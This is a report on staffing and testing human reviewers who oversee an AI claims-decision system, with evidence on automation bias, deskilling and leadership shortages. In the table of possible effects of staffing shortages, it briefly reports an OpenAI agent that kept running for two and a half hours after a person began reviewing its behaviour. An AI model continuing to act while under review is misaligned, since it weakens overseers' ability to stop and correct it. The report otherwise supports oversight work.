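When the insurer's system accepts a claim in the upper confidence band, the odds are 24 to 1 that its decision is right. If a reviewer feels uneasy about the decision, and such unease is three times as common with wrong decisions as with right ones, the odds fall to 8 to 1, so the decision is still 89% likely to be right. Reversing it would be justified only by evidence more than 24 times as common with wrong decisions as with right ones. A signed policy that contradicts the system's reason for its decision could meet that standard. In the lower band, where the odds are only about 2 to 1, much weaker evidence is enough.

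Less accurate reviewers can still find such evidence. They may have information that the system lacks, or notice a mistake that is easier to check than the whole case, such as a test result that belongs to another patient. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they gathered and used soft information (knowledge that is hard to reduce to numbers), and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

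A reviewer who has doubts but no strong evidence can hold the case and get more information. A doctor might order another test, and a reviewer at the insurer might call the customer or ask a specialist.

### Running a known-answer test

A known-answer test places cases with known right answers in a reviewer's queue to measure the reviewer success rate. In airport security, software similarly adds images of weapons and other threats to X-ray scans of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output for the same purpose.

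The insurer could test each reviewer with 50 past claims:

1. **Match the normal queue.** The system is right on 66% of referred claims, so the test should contain 33 right decisions and 17 wrong ones. The errors should include both wrong refusals and wrong payments. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, similarly gave education experts some scores that were too harsh and others that were too lenient.
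2. **Establish the right answers.** Two experienced claims handlers should decide each claim separately, without seeing the system's decision. The analyst should leave out any claim on which they disagree.
3. **Hide the test cases.** The analyst should update names and dates, then add about five claims a day for two working weeks, at different times of day. The software must prevent these claims from triggering real payments or letters.
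4. **Set the pass mark first.** Here it is 86%, the break-even rate from "Setting the threshold for human review".
5. **Tell reviewers that testing takes place.** They should know why the insurer does it and how it will use the results, but not which claims are tests.

A test needs both correct and incorrect claims. If every claim contained an error, a reviewer could get a high score by distrusting everything, and the sudden run of errors would make reviewers more alert than usual.

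Suppose a reviewer decides 36 of the 50 claims correctly, or 72%. The 95% interval, which shows how far chance could have affected the result, runs from 58% to 83%. Even the top of that range is below 86%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If all reviewers performed at this level, the insurer's reliability would be:

R = 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 91.2%

Accuracy would be about 91%, not the expected 94.8%. The insurer would make 176 wrong decisions a day instead of 104. Without review it would make 200, so 40 hours of review a day would prevent only 24 errors.

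A reviewer who accepted all 50 decisions without reading them would have scored 66%. Since 66% is inside the interval, the test cannot rule out that this reviewer adds nothing. The analyst should therefore look separately at the errors the reviewer corrected and the right decisions they kept. Two reviewers could reach 72% in very different ways:

| | Errors corrected, out of 17 | Right decisions kept, out of 33 | Total right |
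|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| Reviewer B | 15 | 21 | 36 |

Reviewer A accepts too many of the system's decisions. Reviewer B finds nearly all the errors but also overturns more than a third of the correct decisions, so telling B to be more sceptical would make B's reviews worse.

To help explain a low score, the analyst could give the reviewer a second test with similar claims but without the system's decision. If the reviewer does much better, automation bias or anchoring is the likely cause. If the score stays low, the reviewer may lack knowledge or the files may lack documents. Errors that cluster late in a shift suggest fatigue or falling vigilance. A better score without a time limit suggests the target is too demanding.

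A team can still meet its target when one reviewer scores poorly. If the insurer's other eight reviewers each scored 90% and all nine handled the same number of claims, the average would be 88% and R would be 94.4%, above the 94% target.

A 50-case test can identify a weak reviewer but is too small to prove that a good one meets the standard. A reviewer who got 45 cases right would score 90%, with a confidence interval from 79% to 96%. Raising the lower end to just above 86% would take about 300 cases, with 270 right. The insurer can reach 300 cases by combining several reviewers' results, as long as it also checks for large differences between the reviewers.

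If the whole team really is right only 72% of the time, raising the threshold would not help, because it would send reviewers more claims that the system decides better than they do. The insurer would have to improve its reviewers or the system, or stop settling some types of claim automatically.

Known-answer tests can include only errors that somebody has already found, so the insurer should keep adding mistakes discovered through audits and customers' appeals. It should also retire old test claims before reviewers start to recognise them.

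### Warning signs between tests

Routine records can suggest when a reviewer needs another test. Each sign can also have a harmless explanation.

| Warning sign | Example at the insurer | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very short reading times | Reviews that normally take six minutes take one | An unusual number of simple claims |
| Override rate near zero | A reviewer changes 2% of referred claims, although the system is wrong on 34% | The system has improved |
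| Reading time does not rise with difficulty | A 60-page file takes as long as a five-page one | Most of the extra pages are irrelevant |
| Fewer questions when more is at stake | A reviewer no longer asks for evidence on large claims | The system now collects it beforehand |

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They probably spent some of the extra time making the repair, so the difference does not measure exactly how much longer they spent checking.

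Keyboard activity would be a poor measure of attention. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a hidden defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure.

An override rate is useful only when compared with the system's error rate. In the earlier example, the insurer's reviewers would correct 120 errors and overturn 24 right decisions a day, changing about 36% of referred claims. A rate near zero in that queue means that reviewers are missing most errors. A near-zero rate could be reasonable for a type of action on which the system is almost always right.

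Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable when people try to meet it. A reviewer who knows the insurer is timing them can leave a file open while doing something else. The insurer should therefore use these signs to decide when to test or help a reviewer, not to make decisions about pay or discipline.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

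**Reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the system's answer.** This directly addresses anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which features that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance. Such features take time, and users may dislike them. The insurer could require this step for high-tier actions and a random share of ordinary referrals, which would also show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the system's decision.

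**Explanations should give reasons that people can check.** The loan officers benefited from seeing factors they could compare with the application, while the innovation evaluators became more compliant after reading persuasive explanations. The insurer should show the policy clause, the document and the calculation behind a decision before any written justification.

**Limits on overrides make sense only where the system decides better than the reviewer.** The vending machine company improved its results by making workers choose their overrides carefully. A similar limit would harm the insurer's referral queue, where reviewers need to change about a third of decisions. It would better suit a supervisor who can reverse high-confidence decisions.

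**Organizations should remove bad incentives before adding bonuses.** Holstein and colleagues tested their model on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. The maximum pay was the same in every group.

| Payment | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people were better than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for each right answer | 64.3% | 49.9% |
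| A smaller reward, plus a bonus for any right answer reached independently | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| A smaller reward, plus that bonus only when the AI's confidence was low | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The targeted bonus helped most where people could improve on the AI's answers, but participants offered it found the work more demanding and completed fewer images. With the general bonus, people often chose to answer independently and then submitted the AI's answer. In a separate experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters scored 68.9% with a bonus for accuracy and 67.3% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The insurer should therefore start by dropping any target that rewards fast acceptance, because this costs little and gives reviewers no bonus to game.

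The coders improved after seeing their results, which suggests that reviewers should learn soon after the test, while they still remember the claims, which planted errors they missed. The analyst should show them the evidence they overlooked as well as their score.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend **scheduled breaks and changes of task**, based on vigilance research and experience with other automated systems. There is less direct evidence from people who review AI decisions, so the insurer should test its own schedule. It could compare reviewers' scores on known-answer cases in the first and last hours of a shift, then schedule reviews of sampled accepted claims, where errors are rarest, for the hours when reviewers do best.

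## Recruiting, training and keeping skills

When a reviewer does badly on a known-answer test, the insurer must choose between training that person and recruiting another. Either way, it needs to know what the job requires. It also needs a way to keep reviewers' skills from fading once the AI system does most of the work.

### What the job requires

Reviewers and supervisors need to know the subject, understand basic statistics, recognise the known ways the system fails and be willing to stop it. The insurer can test each of these with a short task.

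| Requirement | How an overseer uses it | Task for a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Sees that the policy covers a claim the system has refused | Decide ten old claims from the documents alone |
| Basic statistics | Compares a confidence level with past results | Explain whether four errors in a sample of 50, instead of the usual two, mean the system has got worse (the sample is too small to tell) |
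| The system's known failures | Looks harder at the kinds of claim it gets wrong | Read a one-page list of past faults, then find two of them in a batch of claims |
| Willingness to stop the system | Pauses payments before the cause of a fault is clear | Run a simulated shift in which payments start to look wrong and a manager wants to keep going |

A new recruit can learn on the job how the system fails. Recruits need to understand percentages and samples, but only the model analyst needs more statistics than that.

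Whether a supervisor is willing to stop the system depends on the employer as well as the person hired. On the figures in "Stopping, correcting and taking over from the system", the shift supervisor should pause payments whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 6%. When the chance is close to 6%, about 16 in 17 pauses would prove unnecessary. If managers treat every false alarm as a mistake, supervisors will soon learn to wait before pausing payments.

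### Subject experts or technical staff

An employer can hire people who know the subject and teach them about AI, or hire technical staff and teach them the subject. Faas and colleagues, who ran the workshops on checking AI-marked answers, similarly distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Their participants were domain experts, and they were more positive about using their knowledge of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find wrongly awarded marks than about checking every answer. This suggests that domain experts can make good use of some technical training.

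Anthropic analyzed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often. The gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers.

These figures come from the company that sells the agent. A session counts as a success if the user got what they wanted, with evidence such as passing tests. The figures are therefore better evidence that non-engineers can direct an agent than that they can find its hidden mistakes.

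Technical staff are better at finding faults that show up in logs or in patterns across thousands of cases, but worse at reviewing a single disputed claim, which requires knowing what a policy normally covers and what a roofer's invoice normally looks like. An experienced claims handler could probably learn to read a calibration table in a few days, while a data scientist would need far longer to learn claims handling.

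The insurer should therefore recruit its reviewers and shift supervisors from claims handling and hire a technical specialist as model analyst. The handlers it recruits need to be competent, but not necessarily its most senior. If the AI system writes software, the engineers are the subject experts, so there is little need to choose between subject and technical expertise.

### Oversight inside existing jobs

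Many people already oversee AI without a title or any time set aside for it. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who work mostly on a computer. Glean, which sells AI software to companies, ran the survey in December 2025 and January 2026. Workers estimated that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours "botsitting", Glean's word for making AI usable.

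Only some of those 6.4 hours are oversight. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* divides most of them into 2.3 hours giving AI the context it lacks, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging its mistakes. Supervising and debugging together take 3.9 hours, or about a tenth of a 40-hour week, which is a better estimate of the oversight in these jobs. All the figures are workers' own estimates, and Glean has a commercial interest in the result because its product supplies AI with context.

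Debugging seems to be the most tiring part of working with AI. Workers were 40% more likely to report feeling worn out by AI for every additional 10% of their AI time they spent debugging. Many also let work through unchecked, and 41% said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked.

What managers measure may make some difference. Glean asked workers about a range of lapses, including delivering AI work they had not verified or did not understand. Where the employer measured only productivity, 74% admitted to at least one lapse, compared with 64% where it also measured quality. The gap is modest, and employers who measure quality may differ in other ways too.

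In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They use the term "meta-work" for tasks such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. A session can last a minute or an afternoon, so the figure does not measure how much of their working time employees spend managing agents.

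Some teams cannot read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. The estimates are 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

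Overseers in such jobs therefore need to be good at choosing what to read. The agents give them little help in telling which requests matter most. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask someone to open a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger.

### Demand and pay

The hiring evidence suggests that employers are changing existing jobs more than creating new ones. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, their companies had made few people redundant but were recruiting less. AI was often most useful where an employer had redesigned jobs to suit it.

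Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic are giving more weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Junior employees' share of staff in technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

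Anthropic is an unusual employer. It is growing quickly, it sells the AI that its staff use, and the 58 companies are its customers. The insurer should not assume that the market for claims reviewers is moving the same way.

Pay is harder to establish. Official statistics classify people by occupation, so a claims handler who spends the whole week reviewing an AI system's decisions still counts as a claims handler. Job adverts are also hard to compare, because employers use titles such as "AI agent manager" for different kinds of work.

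The insurer could start from the local pay rate for an experienced claims handler and add to it for new responsibilities, such as the supervisor's authority to halt the system. Reviewers handle the difficult claims, and the system gets a third of those wrong, so it would be a mistake to pay reviewers less on the grounds that the system does most of the work.

### Skilled work or taking the blame

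Oversight is arguably skilled work that employers will have to pay well for. In the coding sessions Anthropic analysed, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. If AI takes over execution, the work left for people is mostly judgement. Bastani and Cachon's research on vigilance also gives employers a reason to pay more as systems improve. But neither study shows that employers are paying more.

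The writer Cory Doctorow is much less optimistic. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, he borrows a distinction from automation theory. A "centaur" is a person helped by a machine, and a "reverse centaur" is a person used as a machine's assistant.

Doctorow's example is a summer reading guide from the publisher Hearst that recommended books a chatbot had invented. One freelance writer had produced almost all of the 64-page supplement, a job that would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow concludes that nobody could have checked so much material properly, and that the publisher was in effect paying the writer to take the blame.

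Doctorow infers from the workload that the publisher told the writer to use AI, but he does not know this. One case cannot show how common such jobs are. But his description closely matches an overseer who lacks the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary.

By contrast, Doctorow describes using AI to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts to find a half-remembered quotation, then checking the passage against the audio. Doctorow chose the tool, had time to check the result and could have ignored it.

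The same job title could cover either kind of work. A reviewer at the insurer who has six minutes, the original documents and the power to change the decision has a skilled job. An employee who approves a claim every 18 seconds is a reverse centaur. The first job could turn into the second if a storm doubled referrals and managers cut the time for each.

The insurer can guard against this by letting reviewers enforce the workload cap described in "How many reviewers are needed". One missed error is poor grounds for disciplining anybody, because even at the expected 90% success rate, the team will decide 40 referred claims wrongly every day.

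In the survey, 28% of AI users also said they had blamed AI for their own mistakes, according to Glean. An action log of what the system proposed and what the reviewer changed protects the employer as well as the employee.

### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Faas and colleagues studied how eight university tutors experienced reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students over a longer period. The researchers sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave them four questionnaires.

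The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom in how they did the work, but they found it repetitive and described it as tiring, boring and tedious. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

The tutors also lacked a common standard. One saw a problem in one chat and its opposite in another. Another wanted more guidance so that everyone would work toward the same goal. Most did not gain confidence with practice. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's sense of mastery rose, and some tutors' fell.

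In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message the student and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions to address the tutors' most common criticisms, for example by telling it to give hints that reveal less.

Afterwards, the sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and did not change for the eighth. The tutors liked being able to choose conversations and share them, but they still doubted whether their feedback made a difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot solve this problem if overseers never see what their interventions change.

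The researchers introduced all the changes at once to a very small group, so the study cannot show which changes helped. It also measured how the tutors felt about the work rather than how many faults they found.

The insurer's reviewers could easily share difficult claims and agree how to treat them. They could also choose the order in which they review claims, but letting them choose which claims to review would be risky because the dull ones might go unread. The model analyst should tell reviewers whenever one of their reports leads to a repair. Before claims handlers accept the post, managers should tell them how much of the week they will spend reviewing.

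### Why automation erodes the skills it depends on

Overseers can lose skill even if they find the work interesting. In the 1983 paper introduced in the first section, Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that operators need in order to supervise it. The argument has several steps:

1. People keep a skill by using it. An experienced operator who only monitors a process for long enough becomes an inexperienced one.
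2. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work needs the most skill.
3. Operators learn to diagnose faults by acting and seeing whether the action worked. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
4. The first people to supervise an automated process learned to run it by hand. Their successors will not have done so.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Two remedies are a short period of hands-on work in each shift and practice on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

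The insurer's reviewers are better placed to keep their skills than Bainbridge's operators because they decide dozens of difficult claims a day, though usually with the system's answer in front of them. The shift supervisor gets less practice because serious faults are rare. The team that would settle urgent claims by hand during a suspension may get none.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

Direct evidence that people lose skill after working with AI is still scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured this loss, by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology (2025).

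The study took place at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. It covered only examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

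| | Examinations without AI | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study's main weakness is that it compared one period with another, without assigning doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the patients may have differed, or that detection may have changed with the season or over time for some other reason. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a medical commentary, also urges caution, though it accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues,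 2026), a prospective trial by researchers in Norway, is also worth consulting before making a decision about colonoscopy.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have had their skills but searched less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out. This matters for training, because a reminder or a change of routine might restore attention quickly, while lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

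A similar fall would put the insurer below its 94% reliability target. If its reviewers' success rate dropped six points, from 90% to 84%, overall reliability would fall from 94.8% to 93.6%. Reviewing claims is very different from searching a colon, so this is only an illustration of how small the insurer's margin is.

Software engineers have similar worries. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in 2025, when they reported using Claude in 60% of their work. Some worried about losing skills and having less contact with mentors. Their accounts show concern but do not measure any loss.

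The evidence is consistent with Bainbridge's argument but far from conclusive. The precautions are cheap enough that the insurer should take them anyway.

### A training plan for the insurer

The plan below covers the insurer's nine reviewers and its shift supervisors. The time estimates assume that deciding a claim without the system's help takes 12 minutes, twice as long as an ordinary review.

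| Part of the plan | How often | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised cases | Each new reviewer's first 100 referrals | At least 20 hours per recruit, including the colleague who checks them |
| Work without AI | 100 claims a week across the team | 10 extra hours a week |
| Feedback on overrides | An hour a month for each reviewer | 9 hours a month |
| Simulated failures | Two hours every quarter | 18 hours a quarter, plus the supervisors' time |
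| Rotation | One reviewer away from the queue at any time | None, if a qualified claims handler takes their place |
| Requalification | 50 known-answer claims twice a year | 45 hours each time |

Excluding supervised cases, the training takes the reviewers about 15 hours a week in total. The six reviewers on duty have 100 spare hours between them in a five-day week, and the weekly sample of accepted claims takes 40. The training fits in the remaining 60 hours, but the insurer has to put it on the rota, because training left for quiet afternoons will not happen in a busy month.

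**Supervised cases.** A new reviewer decides each claim, and an experienced colleague checks the decision before it takes effect. The colleague should first decide the claim separately, to avoid simply agreeing with the reviewer. A recruit who has never handled claims should spend time settling them by hand before reviewing any. Otherwise they would learn what a correct decision looks like mainly from the system's proposals.

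**Work without AI.** The insurer already checks 400 accepted claims a week. If reviewers decide 100 of these without seeing the system's answer, each gets about 11 claims of practice a week, and the answer can't influence those checks. Accepted claims are the easier ones, so reviewers also get useful practice from the referrals on which they record their own decision before seeing the system's.

Nobody knows how much practice is enough, but the insurer can find out for its own claims handlers by testing how well they decide claims without AI, both before it introduces the system and every few months afterwards. Without the first test, it will have nothing to compare later scores with. If scores fall, it should increase the practice.

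**Feedback on overrides.** Each month, the model analyst should use audits and customers' appeals to show reviewers which of their overrides were useful and which were harmful. The analyst should also tell them about any repairs that resulted from their reports.

**Simulated failures.** The analyst can replay old claims on a copy of the live display, make 30% of the automatic payments wrong, and time how long the supervisor takes to notice the fault and pause the system. Some exercises should contain only a harmless surge in claims, so that supervisors do not learn to pause the system every time. Others should remove something supervisors rely on, such as the usual stop control or a manager they can reach by phone.

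The next real fault may be unlike any of these, so the exercises should focus on decisions that apply to most faults: what to pause, whom to call and which claims to settle first. The team should also practise settling urgent claims by hand, using the records it would have if the system were off.

**Rotation.** If one reviewer is always away from the queue, each spends about one week in nine on other work. They could handle customers' appeals, except those against their own decisions, or sit with the analyst. This relieves monotony and shows reviewers what happens after a wrong decision. It also gives the insurer a reserve of claims handlers who know the review work and can help after a storm. But people who move often may never become expert in an unusual type of claim, so the insurer should exempt a few specialists.

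**Requalification.** Every reviewer, however experienced, should retake the known-answer test. With a pass mark of 86%, a reviewer needs 43 right out of 50. Chance affects the result:

| Reviewer's true success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 72% | 2% |

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time therefore fails about one test in eight through bad luck. If all nine reviewers were that accurate, at least one would fail in about 69% of test rounds. After a first failure, the insurer should give the reviewer a second test on new claims, which someone that accurate would again fail only about 12% of the time. A reviewer who fails both should go back to supervised cases until they pass.

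## How a shortage of senior technical leaders affects safe deployment

At the insurer, the senior technical leader approves the system and chooses the threshold that reviewers work to. These decisions shape everyone else's work, even that of reviewers who pass every test. If the post is empty, or one person holds it for too many systems, the decisions may come late or get little thought.

### Decisions that need a senior technical leader

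Five decisions need someone with both the expertise to tell whether the evidence is good enough and the rank to refuse a launch that the sales department wants.

| Decision | What the leader has to judge | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a deployment | Whether the tests resemble the work the system will do | Keeping flood claims out of the launch because the test set had very few |
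| Accept the remaining risk | Whether the errors that review will miss are tolerable, and who suffers from them | Signing for about 104 wrong decisions a day |
| Set thresholds | Whether the confidence levels hold on the organisation's own cases | Referring claims below 0.90 to meet the 94% target |
| Resolve escalations | Which explanation of a problem is right | The analyst blames a software update, and the head of claims blames a storm |
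| Order suspension and restart | How far a fault extends, and whether a repair has worked | Extending a supervisor's halt, then deciding when to end it |

The second decision is easy to overlook because organisations often make it by default. When they launch a system, they accept its remaining errors, whether or not anyone has written down how many to expect.

At the companies that build the most advanced AI, people still make the most serious of these decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list the decision-makers as chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and "responsible scaling officers", who oversee a company's rules for developing more powerful models. Their decisions include whether to approve an expensive training run, release a model or weaken the oversight of AI agents.

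### Evidence of a shortage

Official statistics do not count people qualified to approve an AI system, so the nearest public evidence covers wider groups. In March 2025, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the digital and data posts advertised in civil service recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 70% of responding government bodies said difficulty attracting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to using AI.

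These figures come from public bodies with no commercial interest in the results, and they show that hiring is difficult. But they cover one government and include many junior posts. A bank that pays several times a civil service salary may not have this problem.

The more dramatic figures come from companies with a product to sell. *DDN Report Finds 98% AI Infrastructure Skills Gap* (Blake, 2026) summarises a report by DDN, a data storage company. The missing skills include managing clusters of AI chips and automating the steps that put a model into use. A company could have these skills and still have nobody fit to decide whether the model should make decisions about customers. DDN also found that 54% of organisations had delayed or cancelled AI projects in two years, which could have many causes besides a lack of skills.

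Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) reports that European employers advertise one AI governance job for every seven jobs building AI. Vanta, which sells compliance software, took the ratio from a study of job adverts by another company, Axipro. The ratio alone does not show a shortage, because one person can govern the work of several builders, and an advert shows that an employer wants someone, not that it failed to find them. It is more telling that employers with over 5,000 staff placed half of the governance adverts. Medium-sized companies may struggle to compete with them if there are few candidates.

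Boards may lack expertise too. *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents a commentary by Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI. He cites a survey in which only 29% of leaders said their board had the right expertise to advise on using AI. He also cites a finding that 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI. Some of the others may have oversight they do not disclose.

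These sources make it plausible that qualified leaders are hard to find, particularly for public bodies and smaller companies. They do not establish how large the shortage is or whether it is widespread.

### Four reasons for an empty post

An employer that cannot fill a post may blame a skills shortage when the cause is its own budget or rules, and each of these causes needs a different response.

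| Cause | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few qualified people | Few suitable applicants, even at the going rate | Training, or sharing experts with other organisations |
| No budget | Everyone agrees that somebody should do the work, but nobody has advertised the post | Funding the post before approving more systems |
| Low pay | Suitable candidates apply but decline the offer | Higher pay |
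| No authority | Somebody holds the post but cannot delay a launch, or good people leave it | Written power to refuse and suspend |

The UK figures fit the third row at least partly, since the government cited uncompetitive pay as a problem in its January 2025 review of its digital services. In the last row, the organisation chart looks complete. The insurer can check for this case by asking when the senior technical leader last refused or postponed something, and what happened next. If the leader has never refused anything, the insurer can check whether that is because all the proposals were good.

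### Air traffic control, where the shortage is measured

Air traffic control has better evidence of staffing shortages. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets a staffing target for each facility and counts the certified controllers who work there, so auditors can compare the two. In June 2023, the US transport department's inspector general found that 20 of 26 critical facilities were below 85% of their target. The facility that guides aircraft around New York was at 54%. Controllers were working compulsory overtime and six-day weeks to fill the gaps.

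A 2025 review by the US National Academies found that some facilities had too few air traffic controllers while others had more than the FAA's staffing models called for, a mismatch that a national total would not have shown. Controllers qualify for a particular facility and can need years of training, so a surplus in one city does little to relieve a shortage in another. Similarly, a company with many AI experts can still lack one who understands insurance claims.

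The inspector general described the shortage as a risk to the continuity of air traffic operations, not as a cause of accidents. One reason a shortage may not lead to accidents is that the FAA can reduce traffic when it has too few controllers. In November 2025, during a government shutdown in which controllers went unpaid and absences grew, it ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. Passengers faced delays and cancellations, but the remaining controllers had fewer aircraft to guide.

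Few organisations have a comparable rule for AI. If the insurer's only qualified leader resigned, its system would continue to settle 2,000 claims a day, so the shortage could go unnoticed until something went wrong.

The insurer can still use the same measurement itself. It should list every AI decision system it runs, the decisions each will need from a senior technical leader in the coming year, and the people qualified to make them. This gives the insurer its own staffing figure, which is more useful to it than a survey.

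### How a shortage could reduce safety

A shortage could do harm in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Possible effect | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions come late | Inferred | An OpenAI agent ran for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing its behaviour, but no account blames a lack of senior staff |
| The organisation copies the supplier's threshold | Untested | Calculation shows how it could do harm, but not how often it happens |
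| One person approves too many systems | Inferred | Patent examiners with less time for each application granted more patents, and weaker ones |
| Review exists only on paper | Practice documented, cause inferred | AI companies report that staff may approve work they do not fully understand |

A shortage of senior technical leaders can delay decisions. Delays are dangerous mainly when a system is already running, since a system that has not started cannot make mistakes. The insurer's shift supervisor can halt the system without sign-off, but only the senior technical leader can restart it. If a supervisor halted it first thing in the morning and the leader was away until the next day, 2,000 claims would be waiting. A supervisor who expects that backlog may hesitate to halt the system at all.

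Suppose the insurer copies the confidence threshold of 0.80 that its supplier recommends. The supplier recommends it because, at its other customers, decisions with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 were right 85% of the time. At the insurer, only 70% of decisions in that range are right. Half of the insurer's 400 low-confidence claims fall in that range, so reviewers would see only the other 200.

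| | What the supplier's figures predict | What the insurer would get |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 1,600 high-confidence claims | 64 | 64 |
| Errors in the 200 claims between 0.80 and 0.90 | 30 | 60 |
| Errors in the 200 claims that reviewers decide | 20 | 20 |
| Reliability | 94.3% | 92.8% |

The supplier's threshold would produce 144 wrong decisions a day, 40 more than the insurer's own threshold. A busy manager would still have good reason to accept it, because it appears to meet the 94% target and halves the reviewers' work. The insurer needs someone who knows that the threshold must be tested on its own claims and has the authority to insist on that test.

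A leader responsible for too many systems cannot give each decision enough time. For example, if each running system needs 20 decisions a year, such as renewing a threshold or assessing a supplier's update, and each decision takes five hours to do properly, one system needs 100 hours a year. A leader who can spend ten hours a week on this for 46 weeks has 460 hours, enough for four systems with 60 hours left to assess a new one. With 12 systems, each decision would get less than two hours. The leader would still sign every form on time, so a count of completed approvals would not show that the reviews were rushed.

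Two sources suggest that weak review of AI output is common, at least for code. Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier AI company's report that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Blake cites a survey by the software company Spacelift in which 78% of organisations used AI to write the code that configures their computing infrastructure, without human review. Neither source shows that additional senior staff would have prevented this, because people also skip reviews when they are in a hurry or trust the tool too much.

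### What Amazon did after its outages

A 2026 dispute about Amazon shows how hard it can be to establish who must approve what. In early March, a failure in Amazon's shopping site and app left some customers unable to check out or see prices. The Financial Times then reported that the company would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the report, which drew on internal briefs and an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president.

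Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said none of the incidents under discussion involved code written by AI, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

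The report of the sign-off rule is therefore disputed and does not establish that Amazon adopted the rule. The company may have considered it and dropped it, or the email may have described something narrower.

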